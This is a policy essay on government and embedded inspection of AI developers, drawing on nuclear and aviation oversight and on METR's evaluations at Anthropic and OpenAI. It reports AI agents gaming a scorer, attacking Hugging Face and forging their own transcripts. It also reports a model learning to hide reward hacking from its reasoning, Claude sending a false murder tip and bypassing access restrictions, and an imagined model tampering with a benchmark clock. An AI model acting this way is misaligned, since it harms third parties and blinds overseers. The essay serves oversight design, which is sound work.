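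The NRC argues that plants have become safer since 2000 and that some inspections take many hours and find almost nothing. That is a fair argument for dropping particular procedures, but the plants' good ratings are weaker evidence, because Davis-Besse had good ratings too. The NRC planned about 2,165 baseline hours per site each year when the current process began in 2000. *NRC Modernization is a Welcomed Change*, from the industry's trade association, NEI, says that over 1,200 will remain. Davis-Besse received 1,422 in 1999, which its investigators considered very few. These figures may not count exactly the same work, and a plant with problems will still get extra hours. But giving more of the work to generalists seems risky, because the resident inspectors at Davis-Besse failed mainly for lack of specialist knowledge.

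### Why aircraft makers check their own designs

An aircraft maker must show the FAA that a new design meets thousands of detailed requirements. For each one, somebody has to examine the drawings, calculations or test results and formally find that the design complies. Federal law lets the agency delegate this work to private people and companies, known as designees, and US regulators used them before the FAA existed.

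The FAA used to appoint individual engineers at the manufacturers and deal with them directly. Under a newer system, which Boeing joined in 2009, it authorises the company as a whole, and the company sets up a unit of its own employees to make findings on the government's behalf. By the time of the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing had about 1,500 people in this unit, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45.

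The FAA delegates mainly because it cannot hire enough engineers. In 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. The manufacturers' engineers also know the designs better than any official could. The system also had a good safety record. In the nine years before the first MAX crash, accidents on the major US airlines killed one passenger.

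In principle, the FAA's own engineers review the newest and most dangerous features, and the agency delegates review of the rest. But it learns which features are new and dangerous largely from the manufacturer.

### What Boeing did not tell the FAA about the 737 MAX

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more efficient Airbus. It wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, and it promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. The MAX had larger engines, mounted farther forward, which changed how it handled in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without any action by the pilots.

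In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. In 2020, investigators for the House transportation committee reported that four of Boeing's designees knew about the test and none told the FAA.

The following year, Boeing employees discussed what to call the MCAS software. They expected that presenting it as a new function would mean more certification work and perhaps more pilot training, so they decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to a system the 737 already had. A designee agreed. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that this description was one reason the FAA paid MCAS little attention. The agency left much of the assessment to Boeing's designees.

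In 2016, after flight tests revealed a handling problem at lower speeds, Boeing extended its MCAS software to those speeds and let each activation move the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. The software relied on a single sensor on the outside of the aircraft. Boeing sent the FAA no certification document that described the change. The agency's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers told the inspector general that they did not. The officials who decided what training pilots needed did not know either.

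Those officials had agreed that year to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, at the request of Boeing's chief technical pilot, because they still believed the software was the weaker version. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the officials about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of the two pilots in 2022.

The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the software pushed the nose down repeatedly until the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Many pilots learned that MCAS existed only after the crash. The FAA sent airlines a warning but let the aircraft keep flying. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people.

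The designees were supposed to represent the FAA, but Boeing chose them, paid them and decided whether to promote them. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Many of them were probably good engineers who wanted a safe aircraft, but reporting a colleague's decision to the government would still have been a serious step against their own employer.

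Delegation was only part of the problem. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that extensive delegation need not make aircraft less safe if the regulator stays properly involved, but it found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The House investigators also found cases where FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own engineers, so being government employees did not guarantee that officials would stand up to the company. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA the job of approving new members of these company units, made it illegal for company managers to interfere with them, and required manufacturers to disclose more about critical systems.

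A government that wanted to inspect AI developers would have even fewer experts than the FAA, and would be tempted to do the same thing by authorising a developer's own safety researchers to certify that a model was ready for internal deployment. Those researchers would understand the model best, but the company would control their careers and what they saw, and their shares in it might be worth more than their salaries. A company could safely do routine work, such as running standard tests, if officials could repeat a sample of the tests, but it should not decide which features are important enough for the government to examine.

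MCAS also shows how an approval can go out of date. A developer might tell its inspectors that an internal agent only suggests code changes, then let it launch experiments by itself a few months later. The original description would have been honest, but inspectors who relied on it would be assessing a system that no longer existed. They would need to see changes to an agent's permissions as they happened, whether or not the company considered them important.

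### The door plug and the inspectors sent to Boeing

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening where some airlines have an emergency exit. The aircraft was only about two months old, and the National Transportation Safety Board found that four bolts that should have held the plug in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug in September 2023 to repair damaged rivets and had closed it without the bolts. They had not recorded the removal, so nobody knew the plug needed a check.

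This failure occurred even though the FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for individual MAX aircraft in 2019 and had its own inspectors issue them instead. By the time the aircraft was finished, the cabin wall hid the missing bolts, and the paperwork showed no problem. In its final report in 2025, the Board mainly blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and supervision of its factory workers. It also criticised the FAA for failing to deal effectively with repeated problems in Boeing's record-keeping.

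Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA, told the Senate that the agency had been too hands-off and had relied too heavily on checking paperwork. The agency limited Boeing to producing 38 MAX aircraft a month and audited its factory for six weeks. It also sent more inspectors to Boeing and its main fuselage supplier, and planned to increase their number from about two dozen to 55. They were to watch the work and talk to employees on the factory floor, much as a resident inspector does at a nuclear plant.

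Tests of finished AI models have the same weakness as inspections of finished aircraft, so inspectors at an AI developer would need to follow the work during a training run. They should also check that staff reliably record changes to the run, because inspectors cannot follow up on unrecorded changes.

The FAA began to return some of Boeing's authority in 2025. It renewed the company's right to use its own designees for three years, starting in June. From 29 September, it let Boeing issue final certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft again, in alternate weeks with the agency. In October it raised the MAX production limit to 42 a month. The FAA argued that sharing the certification work would free its inspectors to spend more time watching critical stages of assembly. That is a sensible exchange if the inspectors do move to the factory floor, since the missing bolts were visible only there.

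## What happened when private evaluators moved into Anthropic?

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its own staff's. This is the closest thing to a publicly known trial of embedded inspection at a frontier developer. Because the METR team has no legal powers, its work can show how much outsiders learn from the inside, but not what happens when an inspector orders a company to change something.

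### The terms

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the company's reasons for hosting evaluators. The company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work. Some of that information would help malicious users, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can study this information in private and publish their conclusions, with whatever evidence they are free to share.

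The METR team works in Anthropic's offices on the company's laptops and has roughly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the evaluators as they would with colleagues who work on similar risks. These details come from a Ukrainian report that quotes the terms at length, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026).

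METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. The company can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories. Сизов lists customer data, legally privileged material and details of how the models are built as examples. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

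Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners at large banks. But a bank supervisor can ask for any report the bank produces, while METR's access is tied to that of Anthropic's risk team. If Anthropic kept a project from that team, METR probably would not see it either.

Anthropic does not pay METR. According to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR refuses donations from AI companies and their employees. Its money comes from individuals, charities and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

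METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. A single outsider can evidently find real weaknesses in a short visit, so standing access is worth the trouble only if it offers something more.

Besides METR, Anthropic is working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and it has held early discussions with Hugging Face. Accenture could supply far more people than METR, but it also sells AI services to businesses and may want to stay on good terms with developers. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access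 to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

### How fast is Anthropic speeding up?

On 5 November, METR published its most important findings so far. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving than before, and how much of the speedup came from using AI to do the research. Faster progress leaves people less time to find a model's faults before it helps build the next one.

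The researchers interviewed employees and analysed internal data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). They had therefore started about two months before Anthropic announced the embedded team, and their findings can't all be credited to embedding.

According to a letter by White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models at "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal, such as making a program pass a set of tests, so this estimate may not hold for vaguer work like deciding what to research. METR also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI's own contribution to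 research caused most of the acceleration, with the rest coming from other causes such as more staff or computing power.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but it reported that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative for these conclusions". Anthropic wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the information Anthropic wanted to protect.

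Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Another expert with the same material might have reached a different estimate. Readers have to rely on METR's interpretation of this evidence, the part of the work where judgement mattered most.

The redactions also seem to go further than the October terms suggested. Those terms limited redaction to narrow categories, but for the November assessment Anthropic could redact any non-public information. This may be because the work began before the October announcement. But METR kept the right to reveal how much was missing, and did so in its opening paragraph.

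Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the report on 27 November. White replied a week later that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but that the committee, like other readers, would not get the unredacted report or the omitted information. White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify, and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

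### What METR saw that the public did not

The best evidence for inside access comes from a second report that METR published the same day. Anthropic had given METR the private version of its August 2026 risk report and much other internal data, so METR could compare the company's public statements with its internal writing.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the public and private versions differed. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR used the private figures to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have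 been more informative than "less than two".

The public wording made Anthropic look more certain than it was, though the wording was not false. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but they thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public report would have had little reason to suspect this.

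When METR reported that Anthropic was speeding up, the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Amodei had called for a slowdown less than two months earlier. The evaluators were evidently willing to embarrass their host, at least on a question where it broadly agreed with them.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR had tried a much smaller version of this work at OpenAI in the summer, after the Hugging Face incident. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days in OpenAI's offices instead of the planned two. OpenAI invited them back twice, first to clear up questions about how it had put together the data and then to give them a more complete set, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

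OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Earlier incidents during training were out of scope, as were the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. Within those limits, the team had deep access, receiving more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI paid no fee but supplied free use of its models, which METR valued at about $400,000.

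Many of the agents had accidentally received impossible cybersecurity tasks and began looking for ways to cheat the automated scorer. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board went on to attack Hugging Face, seemingly mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers.

The agents also worked out how to fake parts of their own records, so that a transcript showed a different command from the one an agent had run. METR found successful fakes, all of them small, in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Inspectors would therefore need both complete logs, the lesson of Davis-Besse, and a second source to check them against.

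The transcripts were also so long that the investigators had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The investigators knew that the data missed a small part of the relevant activity.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It let METR publish only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the private report contained more than 100. METR stated that the report notes any other removal that was important to its conclusions. METR saw only a small part of OpenAI but could publish most of what mattered, whereas it saw far more of Anthropic and had to leave out most of its best evidence. Wider access may well lead to heavier redaction, because evaluators see more of the secrets that give a company its lead.

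METR admitted its staff worried that a harsh report on this investigation might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. The worry affected some of their decisions while they drafted, edited and negotiated redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. An evaluator can therefore feel pressure even when the company makes no threat.

### What OpenAI has allowed since

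Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a first phase with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than Altman's promise.

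Two of the evaluators have published their terms in some detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether models try to undermine the methods developers use to control them. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit Transluce says it will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. It says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

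| Evaluator and company | Time | What the evaluator may study | Notable limit on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, summer 2026 | 3 people, 6 days | Records of one incident | OpenAI could redact anything non-public |
| METR at Anthropic, since October 2026 | 6 people, standing access | Roughly what the risk team can see | Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | 6 people, 4 months | Selected models and records from training, testing and internal use | Conversations with staff need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
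| Transluce at OpenAI | 6 weeks from early December 2026 | Selected tests, transcripts and a handful of models | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Transluce can study at least one internal-only model but cannot tell the public what it finds, which is a serious limit given the risks of internal deployment. It will give the full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody other than OpenAI's managers will see them. OpenAI also approves the individual staff members and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

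Apollo's rule about conversations would weaken one of the main advantages of being on site. If a worried engineer tells an evaluator about a problem, Apollo cannot publish it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

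*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the plans for the other two. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. METR will set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a new test of the company's monitoring systems. In October, METR published the results of an earlier three-week exercise of this kind, which found several new vulnerabilities. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz reasonably compares this to contract work.

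Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI did it voluntarily, but argues that it falls short of what Altman promised. That seems right, because each pilot covers a subject that OpenAI agreed to in advance, whereas an employee might come across a problem nobody had thought to include.

These pilots could still catch problems that testing a finished model misses. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites the Hugging Face incident as an example, and adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but the incident supports it.

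### Is METR independent enough?

The harshest criticism came before the METR team moved in. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered with an unqualified no.

Gyges's main objection concerns personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that a financial auditor with such connections would probably have to withdraw. Although METR refuses fees, Gyges traces $10 million of its recent funding, through a programme at the RAND Corporation, to the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former head now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR also accepts free use of AI models, which is worth a lot of money.

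Readers who cannot see the redacted evidence have to trust the people who did, and ties like these make that harder. The ties do not show that METR has softened a finding, and its November reports are some evidence that it has not.

Gyges also argues that METR, with about 35 employees, is far too small to watch a company that employs thousands. This objection is weaker, because the New York Fed's teams were also tiny beside the banks they supervised and coped by choosing what to examine. Six evaluators can do the same, though they will miss things. METR announced in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, so it should be able to hire more people. Finding enough qualified people without ties to the developers may be harder.

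Anthropic's ability to remove METR if the evaluators don't "play nice" may be the most important fact here, though Gyges treats it as the least important. METR's account of its work at OpenAI shows that wanting to be invited back can influence an evaluator's decisions, which would be true even if nobody at METR had a friend at an AI company.

*Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an older statement in which METR said it had not meant to claim to be auditing companies or providing meaningful oversight. Its priority was to develop the science of evaluation so that others, including governments, could use it. The statement predates the placement and does not address Gyges's argument, but it suggests that the comparison with bank supervisors comes more from Anthropic than from METR.

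### What a legal mandate would change

If the law gave inspectors a right to enter, Anthropic could not end their access after an unwelcome report, and they would have less reason to worry about being invited back. They could also choose what to examine, so OpenAI could not have ruled out scrutiny of its internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat, as it did in the summer. Developers that never volunteered would have to admit inspectors too.

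Byrne's committee had to take METR's conclusions on trust. With a mandate, officials could examine the redacted evidence themselves, and a second team could test METR's estimate. The company would have to show the government its secrets, though it could still ask for them to be kept from the public. METR could only publish its opinion, but if the law also gave inspectors power to act, they could require the company to respond when a model seemed to have crossed a warning threshold.

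The public might learn less from government inspectors than it does now from private evaluators. The Fed keeps most of its findings about banks confidential, and an inspector under similar rules might not be allowed to reveal that a company's private risk estimate was less reassuring than its public one. Any mandate modelled on banking would need to protect the freedom to publish that METR already has, or give some of that freedom to private evaluators working alongside the inspectors.

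Legal powers would not make the evidence easier to interpret, either. METR's researchers had extensive data and cooperative hosts but were still very unsure how much AI was contributing to Anthropic's progress. Government inspectors would face the same ambiguous data and enormous logs, and the same risk that an AI agent had altered the logs.

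## What would an inspector need to see?

An inspector with a legal right to see everything at a frontier developer would still have to decide what to ask for. The best way to decide is to start with specific questions, such as what a training run rewarded or whether anyone was watching an internal agent, and then look for the records that answer them.

Every request has a cost. Employees have to find the material, the inspector has to read it, and one more person then knows something that a rival would like to know. It therefore makes sense to begin with the least access that could settle the question. Access can take four forms:

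- a summary, which the company writes for the inspector;
- a query, in which a program searches the company's records and returns an answer, such as a count, without showing the records themselves;
- supervised viewing, in which the inspector reads the originals on the company's computers and takes no copy;
- direct use, in which the inspector searches the records or runs the model without asking each time.

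The table suggests how much access would usually be enough for each kind of evidence. An inspector who found something wrong would need more.

| Evidence | Question it answers | Least access | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training plans and computing use | What is the company about to build, and has it already started? | Summary of the plan, queries of computing records | Rivals could learn its strategy and budget |
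| Intermediate versions, reward design, training logs | What did training teach the model, and when did its behaviour change? | Supervised viewing, with direct use of a few versions | These records reveal its most valuable methods |
| Internal tests, including failed and discarded ones | Has the company reported the results that matter? | Query for a complete list, then supervised viewing of some results | Outsiders may misread a faulty test |
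| The model's written reasoning | How did the model go about its tasks? | Supervised viewing of a sample that the inspector picks | Rivals could use the reasoning to train their own models |
| Internal deployment and its monitoring | What can the model do unwatched, and does the monitoring work? | Queries of permissions, supervised viewing of alerts | A list of gaps would help an attacker |
| Security events and incident reports | What has already gone wrong? | Direct use of the incident register, supervised viewing of the logs behind it | Legal liability, and harm to the organisations affected |
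| Decision records, staff messages, interviews | Who knew about a problem, and what did they do? | Supervised viewing of decisions, private interviews, messages only for a specific concern | Staff privacy and confidential legal advice |

### Before and during training

A training plan sets out how large a run will be, which data and tasks it will use, and what the developer expects the model to be able to do afterwards. The inspector needs it mainly to know when to pay attention, so a summary will usually do. Computing records can show whether the summary left anything out. A developer has to track which team uses which chips and for how long, and an inspector could ask for the totals without learning how the model works. If the known projects leave a large share of the chips unaccounted for, the inspector should ask what those chips were used for.

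During training, the developer saves intermediate versions of the model, called checkpoints. An inspector can work out roughly when a behaviour appeared by giving the same tasks to an early and a late checkpoint. The rules for scoring the model's attempts, called the reward design, may explain why it appeared, because training pushes the model towards whatever scores well. For example, if the rules reward the model for code that passes its tests, the model may learn to alter the tests, which researchers call reward hacking.

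Developers would probably resist showing inspectors their training methods most of all, because these are among their most valuable secrets. But inspectors can do without many of them. They seldom need to know, for example, how a developer got the same result with fewer chips, though they do need to know what the training rewards. They can run saved versions of the model on the company's own computers.

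Inspectors should also ask about tests that the company ran but did not report. Some will have been useless because the task was impossible or the scoring program crashed, while others may have produced an unwelcome result. To tell which are which, an inspector needs a complete list of the unreported tests, the reason for discarding each one, and the original results of a few. Tests use chips too, so the inspector can use the computing records to check that the list is complete.

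### Google's accidental penalty

Many models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they act. This text can omit some of what led to an answer, but it is still useful. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper, found that an AI monitor caught reward hacking much better when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions and outputs.

A developer can spoil this evidence by mistake. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty either by not taking shortcuts or by not mentioning them.

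The model mostly learned to stop mentioning its reward hacking. According to a passage of Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent over the course of training, while signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions fairly measure how often the model hacked, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

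Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. The model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence.

Someone who tested only the finished model might have searched its reasoning for mentions of cheating, found few, and decided that the model was fairly honest. A more careful tester would have checked the solutions and found the hacks that the reasoning didn't mention. But even that tester would not have known that training had made the reasoning less trustworthy, or that the developer could fix the problem by changing one setting. An inspector who had seen the reward design, perhaps in a single afternoon of supervised viewing, could have asked during the run whether the grader could read the model's reasoning.

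The run was small, and Google did not use it for any products. Google also found the mistake itself and published the figures. The case is evidence that a well-intentioned developer can easily make this kind of error, and it gives no reason to think that Google was hiding anything.

### The model at work inside the company

Once a developer starts using a model internally, the inspector needs to know what the model is allowed to do and who is monitoring it. This can matter long before the public gets access. For example, Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview heavily for coding and generating data while only certain customers could use it.

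Companies monitor this work in several ways. In a report on the risks of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lists informal monitoring by employees in the course of their ordinary work, automatic review of sessions with its coding tool, and monitoring of proposed code changes. An inspector could ask some simple questions about each:

- What share of the model's activity does it cover?
- How many alerts did it raise last month, and how long did each wait before a person looked at it?
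- When did somebody last test it with deliberate misbehaviour, and how much did it catch?

Queries can answer most of these questions. Permissions can change after an approval, as MCAS did, so the inspector should also be able to see the current ones at any time. A developer could fairly object to handing over a written list of the monitoring's weaknesses, which would be very useful to a hacker or to a misbehaving model that came across it. The inspector can read the list on the company's premises and leave it there.

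### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page had a police tip form, and the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

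Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days later, as Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) recounts. The police first learned of it when Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

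Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes the tip and several other cases. In the other cases, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. It briefed the White House, notified the agencies, and switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

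An inspector with access to the incident register could have learned of the tip soon after 28 September and asked why the police had to wait another nine days. Later, the inspector could check whether the monitoring had improved before Anthropic restored internet access. But the register would not have helped for the first ten weeks, because nobody at Anthropic knew an incident had occurred. Inspectors therefore need to search the underlying logs, or at least test how well the company searches them.

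Earlier incidents at Anthropic support this more strongly. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company reviewed about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, and found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet.

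The review missed a set of records that contained evidence of a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic found them in August while collecting material to share with METR, according to its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious as these. Anthropic discovered the January break-in because it was preparing to show its records to outsiders, which is some of the best evidence that outside access is useful, even though METR did not make the discovery itself.

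Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists a failure of operational security among the causes, along with the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. An inspector who examined only the models would have missed the faulty test environment.

### Decisions, messages and interviews

Besides logs of what a model did, an inspector may need records of who decided to allow it. The most useful are those a company makes when it approves a large training run or allows a model to start internal work. They should show what the decision-makers had read, whether the safety team objected, and what conditions came with the approval. The lack of such a record for an important decision is also evidence of how the company manages risk.

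Interviews can fill some of the gaps. Like a bank supervisor, an AI inspector could ask several people the same question, such as a researcher, an engineer who runs the computing systems and a member of the safety team. The company should not be able to insist that a manager sit in on the interviews.

Staff messages are more intrusive. An inspector who routinely read them would learn a lot about employees' private lives, and employees might stop writing frankly to each other. A reasonable rule would let inspectors request messages only after formal records and interviews have left a question unanswered, and only messages about a particular event over a short period. The company could withhold legal advice, as Anthropic already can with METR.

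### Access levels in two proposals

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most developed scheme for outside access. Its authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. The paper calls for private auditors to check developers' claims about safety and security, and proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for how far readers can trust an audit.

| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 |
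|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Audits a particular system within a limited time, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best current practice, and the recommended starting point for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted and examines more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
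| AAL-4 | Verifies continuously and can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues would match auditors' access to the scope of the audit and the level of assurance, rather than set a fixed list of documents for each level. That access could cover the inner workings of models, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff. They suggest that only some members of the audit team should see very sensitive material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or that an AI system should summarise it for the team. They would also attach conditions to each finding, so that it lapsed automatically when its assumptions no longer held.

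Government inspectors could use the same scale to state how certain their own conclusions are. Standing access and a legal right to records should let them do better than AAL-1. The legal right alone would not get them to AAL-4, because the obstacles are partly technical. For example, nobody yet has a reliable way to show that a developer's records are complete.

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, from Apollo Research (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), recommends access tiers for a company's own employees, which would determine who may use a powerful internal model and under what conditions. An employee's tier would depend on whether they needed the model for their work and perhaps on a security clearance. The tiers would not give inspectors any information directly, but an inspector could ask for a list of who is in each tier and compare it with the logs of who used the model.

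Stix and colleagues suggest giving governments something closer to a summary. Before using a model internally, the company would write a system card covering the model's capabilities, test results and safety measures, and share it with selected employees and relevant government agencies. Two new bodies inside the company, a board and a technical team, would oversee its internal deployments. The card would have the usual weakness that the company writes it, but agencies would receive it before the model was in use, and inspectors could compare it with the board's minutes.

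### Following an eight-week training run

Suppose a developer plans an eight-week run to make a model better at programming and at running experiments. The company intends to put the model to work on its own research as soon as the run ends. (The company, the inspector and all the figures here are imaginary.)

Before the run starts, the inspector reads a summary of the plan and spends an afternoon looking at the reward design. She notes that the grader, which is another AI model, sees the finished code but not the reasoning behind it. Each week she then receives:

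- the number of chips the run used, compared with the plan;
- scores on each type of task, including similar tasks that the company keeps out of training;
- a list of every change to the run;
- the number of alerts from the monitoring systems and the time staff took to review them;
- 200 transcripts that she has chosen at random.

This takes her about a day a week. In week two the run uses more chips than planned, but the list of changes shows that some machines failed and the engineers repeated a day's work. She checks the dates and moves on.

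In week four, the model's score on one type of task, making slow programs run faster, rises from 52% to 71% in three days. The engineers tell the inspector that it has learned a useful technique, which is plausible because abilities sometimes appear suddenly. But a real technique should also have helped with similar tasks outside the training set, and the score on those is still about 50%. The model has also almost stopped mentioning shortcuts in the transcripts she reads. The only change listed for that week is a restart labelled "infrastructure".

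She opens a deep examination and brings in two specialists. They read the grader's settings from before and after the restart and find that the new settings pass the model's reasoning to the grader. They write 300 new tasks, have the saved versions of the model from weeks three and five attempt them on the company's computers, and check how each version solved them. They also interview the engineer who restarted the run and the head of the monitoring team, separately.

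The week-three version cheated on 9 of the 300 tasks and disclosed it in 8. The week-five version cheated on 45 and disclosed it in 14. It cheated most often by tampering with the clock that measured how fast the program ran. The engineer had switched graders because the new one was cheaper to run. Nobody had tried to hide anything, but the engineer had thought of the switch as a technical change, so the safety team never reviewed it.

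In week six, the inspector presents these results. The company protects the clock, stops the grader from reading the reasoning, and goes back to the version it saved just before the restart. The run will finish about three weeks late. For the rest of the run, the inspector checks whether scores inside and outside the training set rise together, and asks to see every change to the grader, however it is labeled.

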